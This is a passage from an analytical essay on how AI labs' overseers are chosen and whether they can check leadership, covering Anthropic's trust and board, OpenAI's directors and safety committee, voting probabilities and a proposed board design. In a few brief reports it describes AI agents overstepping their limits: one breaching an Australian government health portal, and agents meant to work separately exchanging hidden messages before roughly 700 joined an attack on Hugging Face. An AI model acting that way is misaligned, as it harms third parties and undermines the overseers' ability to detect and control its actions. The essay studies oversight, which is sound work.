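The trustees have mostly chosen business leaders for the board. They first chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, and then Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. In 2026 they added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board, but they lost it when Kreps resigned in May.

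Loops presumed that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in early October, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor before it began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic.

The trustees may not be able to fill all four seats as they like. Zinner's diagram, based on the final prospectus, shows an additional approval requirement for one of the seats. Loops also found signs in the charter that the trust was party to a voting agreement, and thought it might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October.

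Hastings is wealthy and already famous, so he depends little on anyone's opinion. Liddell's standing depends on both large companies and government. Anthropic listed his White House post, his work on several presidential transitions, and his seats on the boards of a fusion energy company and the Council on Foreign Relations. Narasimhan is the only one of the three who currently runs a large company. He also belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations, sits on the University of Chicago's board of trustees, and is a director of the drug industry's US trade association.

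None of these communities relies on Anthropic for income. The nearest thing to a shared audience is other senior executives, and the evidence about them is discouraging. In the Chinese records, the heads of other companies were the least likely to dissent, and American directors who had backed limits on managers were snubbed on their other boards. Executives tend to accept a dismissal for fraud or concealment, so I would expect a mildly negative score if the board dismissed Amodei over a disagreement about risk and a positive one if he had plainly misled the board.

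Apart from the Amodeis, nobody on Anthropic's board has worked in AI safety research. A director who wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore has to rely on management, the company's staff or outside evaluators. I think this makes it harder for the board to check leadership than any director's concern for their reputation does, because directors can't challenge management over a problem they haven't noticed.

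### OpenAI's directors

Altman had rejoined the OpenAI Foundation's board by the time its directors chose Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi as new members. The table lists the board at the end of 2025, after Larry Summers had resigned, plus Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

| Director | Joined | Where their standing mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Technology companies; he runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents |
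| Sam Altman | Rejoined 2024 | OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Silicon Valley; he runs Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Medicine and philanthropy; she formerly led the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Corporate law and media; she was a senior Sony executive |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | National security; he formerly led the National Security Agency |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Academic machine learning, at Carnegie Mellon University |
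| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Infrastructure investment, including data centres |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | AI safety research |

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee but, like Christiano, has no vote on the commercial company's board. Before Christiano joined the committee, its other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

Several of these directors belong to business communities that gain when OpenAI grows. Taylor's company builds on models like OpenAI's, D'Angelo's sells access to them, and Ogunlesi's invests in data centers. Many of their peers admire Altman, and more would lose money if he were suddenly gone. Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi probably have negative scores for dismissing him, though D'Angelo has already helped dismiss him once.

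Nakasone, Seligman and Desmond-Hellmann built their reputations outside OpenAI, and their communities could accept a different chief executive. Kolter is less independent. His university post doesn't depend on OpenAI, but he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and the large labs are its natural customers. Academic machine learning researchers have no settled opinion of Altman, and many of their graduates go to work at OpenAI.

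The committee therefore looks better placed than the full board to check Altman. Only one of its members, D'Angelo, belongs fully to the community that could lose the most from a clash with Altman, and halting a release is a much smaller step than dismissing him.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano is the hardest of these overseers to assess. Almost all his standing comes from the AI safety community, so he depends on a single community about as much as anyone does. He led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and left it to work on safety for the US government. He has worked alongside the leaders of both labs and has written research papers with Dario Amodei.

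Christiano has criticised the AI industry since the day he joined OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can check from outside.

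By November he was blunter. Constantin (2026) reported his podcast comments in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He thought "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. He wanted the labs to stop improving their training methods "right now" and not resume until they had fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people shared this view and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

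Directors of ordinary companies almost never publicly call for their company to stop a central part of its work. Christiano did so about ten weeks after joining the board and was still on it when the interview appeared. His case contradicts the simple claim that overseers with most of their standing in one community will keep quiet. It fits the more careful version well, because many AI safety researchers want the labs to slow down and would probably think better of him for overruling Altman if he could give a good reason.

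Christiano's public comments are weaker evidence of how he would vote. He criticised an industry, which does little harm to a safety researcher's reputation among other safety researchers, and OpenAI's directors must have known his opinions when they chose him. Confronting a particular executive in a closed meeting is different, and so is the audience. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, someone with two audiences may be tough in public and lenient in private. I doubt this describes Christiano, since few people in AI safety would forgive him if they found out, but his interviews can't show whether it does.

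He also has only one vote. If the committee's other four members are still in place and a simple majority decides, he needs two of their votes to halt a release.

A dependence like his can also cause trouble in the other direction. If safety researchers came to see him as cover for OpenAI, they might press him to resign, and the committee would lose the member who knows most about the problem. They might also reward him for halting a release that was safe enough. OpenAI is better off with him on the committee, but staff and investors could easily dismiss a committee made up entirely of people in his position as partisan.

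### What the overseers did in 2026

Four events in 2026 gave the two labs' overseers an obvious reason to act or speak.

In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. If the company followed that rule, the directors approved the change and the trustees had a chance to object. The trust then had only three members, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had joined about a month earlier. Neither the board nor the trust seems to have publicly explained its view. Approving the change isn't proof of deference, because there are respectable arguments for it, such as that a lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause would have given overseers a clear standard to enforce, and they now have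 to argue each case on its merits.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September. It isn't publicly known when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breach or whether it demanded changes. Christiano, who joined after most of the incidents, wrote in his statement that public evidence from the recent incidents suggested it was more than a theoretical possibility that training could lead agents to undermine human control.

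On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. The three disputed this, and Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, so the dispute directly involved Christiano's community. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

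The Foundation's directors do not appear to have said publicly whether they reviewed the decision. Hiring and firing staff is normally management's job, and directors who comment on a personnel dispute risk a lawsuit. But the three researchers feared that the affair had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they were right, the committee has lost some of the information it needs, which gives it a good reason to investigate, whatever it thinks of the dismissals.

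On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers, so the AI safety community is divided over Anthropic's leaders. A trustee who opposed Amodei today would find both defenders and critics there. The trustees seem not to have replied publicly, perhaps only because lawyers usually tell everyone connected with a company to say very little around a share offering.

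#### How much to infer from silence

Oversight bodies usually work in private, so vigilant and deferential ones both say little publicly. Suppose a vigilant body would speak out in 10% of such episodes and a deferential one in 1%. An outsider who began with even odds should put the chance that the body is vigilant at about 48% after one silent episode and, if the episodes are independent, about 41% after four. These rates are invented, but under any plausible ones a few months of silence should change an outsider's mind only slightly.

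Anthropic's trustees may have talked the company out of a worse policy in February, and OpenAI's committee may have delayed unannounced releases. Or both may have accepted whatever management proposed.

### The critics and the companies

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Other critics go further and argue that Anthropic's leaders effectively control board appointments and that the trust provides no meaningful oversight. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern it.

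Anthropic replies that its trustees are independent of both management and investors. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees own no shares and bring expertise from many fields. Its defenders also deny that anyone but the trustees decides whom the trust appoints. OpenAI can point to a committee with written power to stop releases and, since September, to a member who says openly that the industry is on the wrong path.

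I think the critics are right that outsiders have little reason to expect a confrontation, but reputational dependence explains less of this than expected. Most of Anthropic's trustees could vote against Amodei without losing much in their own professions. They are more likely to be held back by limited knowledge of AI safety, limited time, and a habit of trusting capable executives. The worry about reputation applies more to OpenAI's business directors, and the committee matters most there because its members have more varied careers.

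Anthropic's reply is strongest on money and weakest on the empty board seat. The trustees could fill that seat without secret information or a dispute over a particular model, and the vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority. The trustees had known about the vacancy since May, though they may be searching carefully. The company went on to sell shares to the public with a prospectus that described the trust's directors as holding a majority of the board's authorised seats.

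## What board composition lets an oversight body act

Anthropic's trustees left one of their board seats empty for months in 2026. A small calculation can show how the effect of an empty seat depends on the number of votes the other directors can spare. Its probabilities are invented because nobody has measured how often a lab's directors would support a justified case against the chief executive.

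### Votes to spare

Suppose a board's insiders (the chief executive and the directors closest to him) always oppose disciplining him, and each outsider supports a justified case with probability 0.8. A motion needs a majority of the board. The outsiders might judge independently, or they might all belong to one community and always agree, so that they all vote yes with probability 0.8 and all vote no with probability 0.2.

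| Board | Votes needed | Chance of passing, independent outsiders | Chance of passing, one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats, four outsiders | 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Seven seats, five outsiders | 4 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Nine seats, six outsiders | 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nine seats, seven outsiders | 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The top row gives the same 0.41 as the earlier example of OpenAI's four directors, because all four outsiders must agree. In the bottom row, the chances that exactly five, six or seven outsiders vote yes are 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, which add up to 0.85.

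On these boards, independent outsiders pass a justified motion more often than a single community only if the motion can lose two of their votes and still pass. Each member's probability of supporting the motion must also be above about 0.75. If that probability is 0.6, seven independent outsiders pass the motion 42% of the time and a single community passes it 60% of the time.

The figure of 0.80 for a single community is an average, and it could mean that four labs in five have a board that always acts and the fifth has a board that never does. A community doesn't form a new opinion of the chief executive before each vote, so if it sides with him, its members will vote no on nearly every case for as long as he has the job.

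Mixed boards have a clearer advantage in avoiding mistakes. Suppose each outsider has a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified dismissal. On a nine-seat board with seven outsiders, the outsiders would make that mistake 20% of the time if they all came from one community and voted together, but only about 0.5% of the time if they decided independently.

Most real boards fall in between, with several communities that each tend to vote together. If four of the seven outsiders come from one community and three from another, both must agree, and the chance of passing a justified motion falls to 0.64. With groups of three, two and two, the chance is 0.77, because the group of three can still block the motion alone. With groups of two, two, two and one, it is 0.82. No community should hold more outside seats than the number of outside votes a motion can lose and still pass, which here is two.

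#### Empty seats and recusals

In the next table, the board again has seven seats, with three insiders and four independent outsiders, and a motion needs a majority of the directors present.

| Who is in the room | Votes needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 0.41 |
| One outside seat empty | 4 | 0 |
| Chief executive leaves | 4 | 0.41 |
| One outside seat empty, chief executive leaves | 3 | 0.51 |
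| Chief executive and one other insider leave | 3 | 0.82 |

The chief executive's recusal makes no difference on a full board of seven, because a motion that would lose four to three with the chief executive voting against it still fails on a three-three tie. A second recusal doubles the motion's chance of passing. At Anthropic, that would mean both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela sitting out a vote on his dismissal.

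Voting and quorum rules can matter as much as the number of seats. Under Delaware's default rule, a decision needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so a chief executive who stays in the room and abstains has the same effect as one who votes no. The board also normally needs a quorum, meaning a majority of all its seats, to hold a vote. Three outsiders on a seven-seat board therefore can't hold one if the insiders stay away.

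In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discussed the advisory and review bodies that some AI companies set up. They warned that a high voting threshold or attendance requirement can bias a board towards inaction. They also thought a board that can meet only at the company's request could not respond to an emergency.

### Several communities or one

Judged by vote counts alone, mixed boards with votes to spare are better able to act, but this leaves out how well directors work together. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (Zhao, 2022) studied the pay and audit committees of American public companies from 2000 to 2017. It counted two members as connected if they had shared an employer, a school or an outside activity. Over a third of the committees had at least one connected pair.

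Companies with better-connected pay committees overpaid their chief executives less, and companies with better-connected audit committees manipulated their reported earnings less. When a connected member died, both problems grew worse compared with companies that had lost an unconnected member. The benefits were larger where the chief executive was powerful and outside pressure was weak, conditions that also hold at the leading AI labs.

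These ties were between outside directors, whereas the harmful ties in the studies of French and American boards were between directors and the chief executive. Zhao's explanation is that connected directors share information and coordinate more easily, which the silent directors in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model fail to do.

Zhao also suggested that groupthink does little harm on pay and audit committees because their work needs fairly narrow expertise. Overlapping backgrounds probably do more harm on a body that has to notice unfamiliar dangers. Directors from different backgrounds can get to know one another after they join, and regular meetings without management would give them some of the trust that Zhao's connected directors began with.

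Open voting can produce better board decisions than a secret ballot in the model in Malenko (2014), *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards*, although a secret ballot may better protect directors who fear for their standing. Directors who dislike disagreeing openly have more reason to tell one another what they know before the vote, because they expect to go along with the group and want it to be right. This can outweigh the harm from some directors voting against their own evidence. Open voting helps only if directors can talk without the chief executive finding out who spoke against him.

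#### How a divided board keeps a bad chief executive

Mixed boards can also get stuck. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) shows that a board may keep a chief executive whom every director would like to replace. This could happen when a replacement needs the agreement of two directors, one concerned mainly with safety and the other mainly with business.

- A candidate available today is worth 3 a year to the safety director and 1 a year to the business director.
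- Another candidate, available next year, will be worth 1 to the safety director and 6 to the business director.

If the two directors appoint today's candidate, the safety director will refuse to switch next year, and the business director gets 1 + 1 = 2 over the two years. If the business director blocks today's candidate, both will accept next year's, and the business director gets 0 + 6 = 6. So the business director blocks today's candidate, even though both directors prefer that candidate to the incumbent.

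Donaldson and colleagues cite Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive, during which the company went several months without one. Bloomberg reported at the time that some people thought Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, wanted a weak successor so that he could come back. *Deadlock on the Board* (2018), a summary of the model on CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that a chief executive who helps choose directors may deliberately pick people who won't get along, since a deadlocked board will struggle to fire him.

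In the model, a mixed board serves shareholders better than a like-minded one when directors' differences are small, but worse when they are large. The equivalent at a lab would be directors who disagree about how fast to develop AI but all accept, before they join, that a chief executive who hides a failed safety test must be removed. The board can also choose an interim chief executive in advance, so that a vote on removal doesn't become a dispute over the permanent successor.

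Adams and Ferreira's argument about friendly boards implies that a chief executive may tell a divided or hostile board less. A mixed board therefore has a greater need for sources of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

### Secure members and ambitious ones

People who want no further posts have little to fear from a community's anger, but the Chinese voting records suggest that eminent older directors object less. Eminent people also tend to be busy. The police-technology company Axon paid the members of its former AI ethics board for two official meetings a year, according to Schuett and colleagues, who knew of no external ethics board that required full-time work. They expected senior members to have more influence with management, but noted that junior people often do the actual work.

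A mid-career researcher has the time and knowledge but worries about her next job. A lab could reduce that worry by guaranteeing her a salary for a year or two after her term. In the simplified model of career incentives, a director stays quiet if her community mostly disapproves of discipline (g = 0.3), her conscience outweighs the personal burden by 3, and her future posts are worth 10, because 3 − 4 = −1. If a guarantee cuts what she has at stake to 4, she acts, because 3 − 1.6 = +1.4. The guarantee wouldn't be enough for a director without that conviction.

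People who oversee a lab should not go straight to working for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooling-off period before anyone who supervises a lab can take a job there. Such a rule would have stopped Cuéllar from moving straight from trustee to a senior post at Anthropic in August. It would also shrink the pool of candidates. A strict version could exclude many of the people who understand AI safety research best, because the labs are major employers in that field and their staff are likely to become major donors to it.

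An oversight body probably needs both eminent and mid-career members. An eminent chair can propose a dismissal at little personal risk, and mid-career colleagues can do the reading that makes the case convincing.

### Who appoints them, and for how long

Schuett and colleagues argue that a body whose members choose their own successors is more independent than one whose members the company picks. But such a body depends heavily on its first members. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and closed it a week later, after protests over two of its members.

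Self-selection doesn't prevent gradual change either. FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the board's priorities shift as its public members acquire new conflicts of interest. Lab overseers could drift the same way if their institutions start receiving money from a lab's founders.

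Companies have reason to want a say in appointments, but the findings in *Co-opted Boards* are a reason to limit it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's conversion, noted that two directors appointed to its board in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Donaldson and colleagues argue, however, that sitting directors should have some influence over new appointments, because directors who expect to get their way later have less reason to block good decisions now. A reasonable compromise would let the company comment in writing on a shortlist but not see or veto names before then.

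Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that a member's decisions should never count as such a reason. Even with this rule, Anthropic's trustees could drop a colleague who was in the minority by not re-electing them, because trustees serve one-year terms.

A single term with no reappointment would remove that pressure, which seems to have silenced some Chinese directors. The length of the term involves a trade-off. Donaldson and colleagues found that long tenure makes deadlock worse, because directors with years ahead of them have more to gain from blocking a colleague's candidate. But *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) found evidence that protecting boards from shareholders can improve decisions to fire chief executives. It builds on research showing that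 boards make systematic mistakes when they credit or blame chief executives for performance. Directors under less immediate pressure can take longer to find out what went wrong.

Terms of four to six years seem about right, though no study of lab overseers has tested this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary recommends against staggered elections, in which only some directors leave at a time, because voters keep choosing people who will get along with those who remain. But staggered terms are probably the smaller risk for a body that elects its own successors, because replacing all the members at once would remove everyone who knows the company, which would help a chief executive who had something to hide.

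### Technical knowledge

Most boards know little about AI. EqualAI (2026) cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 66% of respondents said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of it, and a survey by an American directors' association in which 18% had an established plan for educating directors about it. These are mostly boards of companies that use AI. Overseeing a company that builds it is harder, and the people who could judge a new training method mostly work at the labs, trained with people who do, or rely on the same funders. Filling every outside seat with them would create a board drawn from a single community.

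A board with no experts is dangerous because its directors would not know which questions to ask their staff. A single expert is hard for the other directors to check. Two experts with different employers and funders can challenge each other in front of the board, and on a nine-seat board with seven outsiders they can't block a motion alone.

Directors' expertise doesn't help if the evidence never reaches them. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. Not For Private Gain recounts that by July about 700 of the agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the messages. Directors who read a quarterly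 summary could hardly have spotted what the engineers missed.

### What willing directors need

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that management had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a lab's oversight body can restrain a company without a crisis, although outsiders don't know which models were involved or why the committee intervened.

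The committee did this with part-time members. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it has hired people to make grants. The group also wants OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Directors who use the company's lawyers to plan a dismissal get advice from people who report to the chief executive.

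Anthropic's trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to the lawyers' account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. The trustees' right is broad, but it is most useful to people who already know what to ask for. Permanent staff would have time to work that out.

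*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that managers at every level have reason to pass on good news and hold back the rest, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the information that matters. Other industries usually address this with an internal audit team that can investigate any part of the company and reports to a board committee. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that such a team would suit AI labs because their boards rely heavily on what executives tell them.

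Internal auditors may not understand the technology. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes co-sourcing, in which the company's own audit team keeps control of the plan and reporting while outside specialists help with particular audits. The specialists also make the findings more credible, which would help a board that later had to defend a decision in public.

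Inspectors general in American government agencies have legal authority to see agency records, subpoena information and receive complaints from whistleblowers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar office for any government-led project to build highly capable AI. A private board has no subpoena power, but a contract could give its staff access to records and a confidential line to employees. If those staff all hoped to work at a lab one day, however, the reputational problem would move from the directors to the people who brief them.

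OpenAI's board published almost nothing to explain its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which is partly why the dismissal was reversed. Directors could write the public statement before they vote, ask their own counsel what they can disclose, and have an outside evaluator confirm the central facts. Writing the statement first would also test the case for dismissal, because directors who can't explain it in two pages probably aren't ready to vote.

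Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a standing record of important decisions that shows who made each one, who challenged it beforehand and what happened. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, but only an outside supervisor would see who objected. This partly answers Levit and Malenko's worry that publishing votes makes directors timid when their audience admires the chief executive.

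In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, whether a board fires its chief executive depends partly on the cost of finding a good replacement and the chance of finding one. Agreeing each year on who would serve as interim chief executive would lower that cost. Boards ordinarily plan for a chief executive's sudden illness, so having such a plan needn't look hostile. OpenAI's board had two interim chief executives in three days. A plan there would also have needed commitments from senior staff and an idea of how the supplier of computing power would react.

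Companies usually promise to pay directors' legal costs and buy liability insurance for them. A director who fights the chief executive and loses could get less help from the company afterwards, so this cover should be paid for in advance and continue after the director leaves. It reduces the financial risk of acting but doesn't protect directors from losing friends or positions.

### What the labs have, and what others propose

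*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The table compares the two labs where overseers have the most power.

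| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body beyond the board | 75% | 0% |
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% |
| Standing group that advises on risk | 10% | 90% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |

Each lab was strong in areas where the other was weak, so either could improve a lot by borrowing from the other. The scores measure what companies had written down, and Stelling and colleagues stress that practice may be better or worse. Anthropic has since created a safety and risk committee. The criteria for board oversight concern whether a body exists and what it can do, so a lab with four overseers willing to act would score the same as one with four whose reputations depended on the chief executive's admirers.

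Rosenbacke and colleagues look for evidence that someone can stop a lab. They define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and add that this person must have "something to lose by not doing so". Showing who can say no requires a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI comes close, with Kolter as the named chair and two formal delays, but the dates and reasons are missing. Anthropic's trust has published no example of using its power against management's wishes.

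They then propose a supervisor inside each lab, paid from a fund that all participating labs contribute to. The supervisor would have a written path for escalating concerns and the power to halt any action on a short published list. The closest model is bank supervision. They acknowledge its failures, including that Switzerland's regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also admit that a lab could withdraw from the contract, and that the people able to do the job have often worked for a lab or will later. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

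Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* draws on the body that rules on content at Facebook and Instagram. It calls for binding decisions, funding that the company can't take back, and overseers who control their own membership. Schuett and colleagues are more cautious about what "binding" can mean, because a company that ignored an outside board would, at worst, be legally liable for breach of contract.

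| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Protection against dependence on the lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | An outside board, if its contract allows | Members choose their successors | Companies may refuse to sign |
| Campos and colleagues | Senior managers, overseen by the board | Auditors report to a board committee | Relies on the board's willingness |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A supervisor inside the lab | Pooled funding, fixed terms, cooling-off period | A lab can withdraw |
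| Tech Policy Press | An outside body | Protected funding and control of membership | Needs the company's consent |

All four proposals mainly cover powers, money and reporting lines. They include much less on how members' careers outside the company affect their votes, although the pooled fund and the cooling-off period would also help with that problem.

### A nine-seat board

The design below combines these choices. It assumes a lab like Anthropic or OpenAI, where a separate trust or foundation appoints the outside directors.

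| Seats | Background |
|---|---|
| 2 | The chief executive and one other executive or founder |
| 2 | AI safety or security researchers with different employers and funders |
| 2 | People who have regulated or investigated hazardous industries, such as aviation or nuclear power |
| 2 | People who have run large organisations and have no business with the lab |
| 1 | A senior lawyer or retired judge, as chair |

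The outside directors each serve one staggered five-year term and can't work for the lab for two years afterwards. Younger members receive a salary during those two years. The board has its own lawyer and a small permanent staff, with a budget fixed several years ahead. The chief executive and any relative must leave the room for votes on discipline. The trust must fill an empty seat within 90 days.

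If each of the four outside groups votes as a bloc and has an 80% chance of supporting a justified dismissal, the motion passes 82% of the time. An empty seat in one of the two-member groups cuts this to 61%, and an empty lawyer's seat cuts it to 51%. If the chief executive also leaves the room, these chances rise to 84% and 90%, because the motion needs four votes instead of five.

Blocking a release should be easier than dismissing someone. A safety committee could consist of one researcher, one former regulator and one lawyer, with the power to delay a release for 30 days. Suppose each member has a 0.8 probability of supporting a justified delay and a 0.2 probability of supporting an unjustified one.

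| Members needed for a delay | Justified delays that happen | Unjustified delays that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 49% |
| Any two | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues favour letting a single objection stop a launch, as in a rocket countdown. That works when a false alarm delays a launch by an afternoon. At a lab that releases a model every few weeks, colleagues and staff would soon resent a member whose objections were wrong half the time, and the member might stop objecting. Requiring two of three members to agree to a delay seems better, with a majority of the full board needed to extend it.

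This board could still fail. Its four communities might not stay separate, particularly if the founders' donations reached several of them. Support in each group could also fall, and at 50% a justified dismissal would pass only 31% of the time.

If the trust or foundation that appoints the directors shares the same attachments, careful rules for the board would achieve little. At Anthropic, the founders could also use their majority of the general vote, and the stockholders their power to amend the trust, to undo the arrangement during a dispute. The permanent staff might become friendly with the people they inspect, or the company might withhold a document the staff did not know existed.

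Seven outsiders from four professions who unanimously removed a chief executive, published their reasons and had an interim successor ready to start would be much harder to dismiss as a clique than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But if most of the staff followed the former chief executive to a company willing to replace their shares, the board would be left overseeing a lab with few researchers.

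The founders would also have to agree to these terms. A lab whose leaders accepted seven independent outsiders, a fixed budget and a supervised stop would probably be one of the labs that needed them least. Others might agree only if a regulator, a large investor or an attorney general required it, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did when OpenAI wanted to convert.
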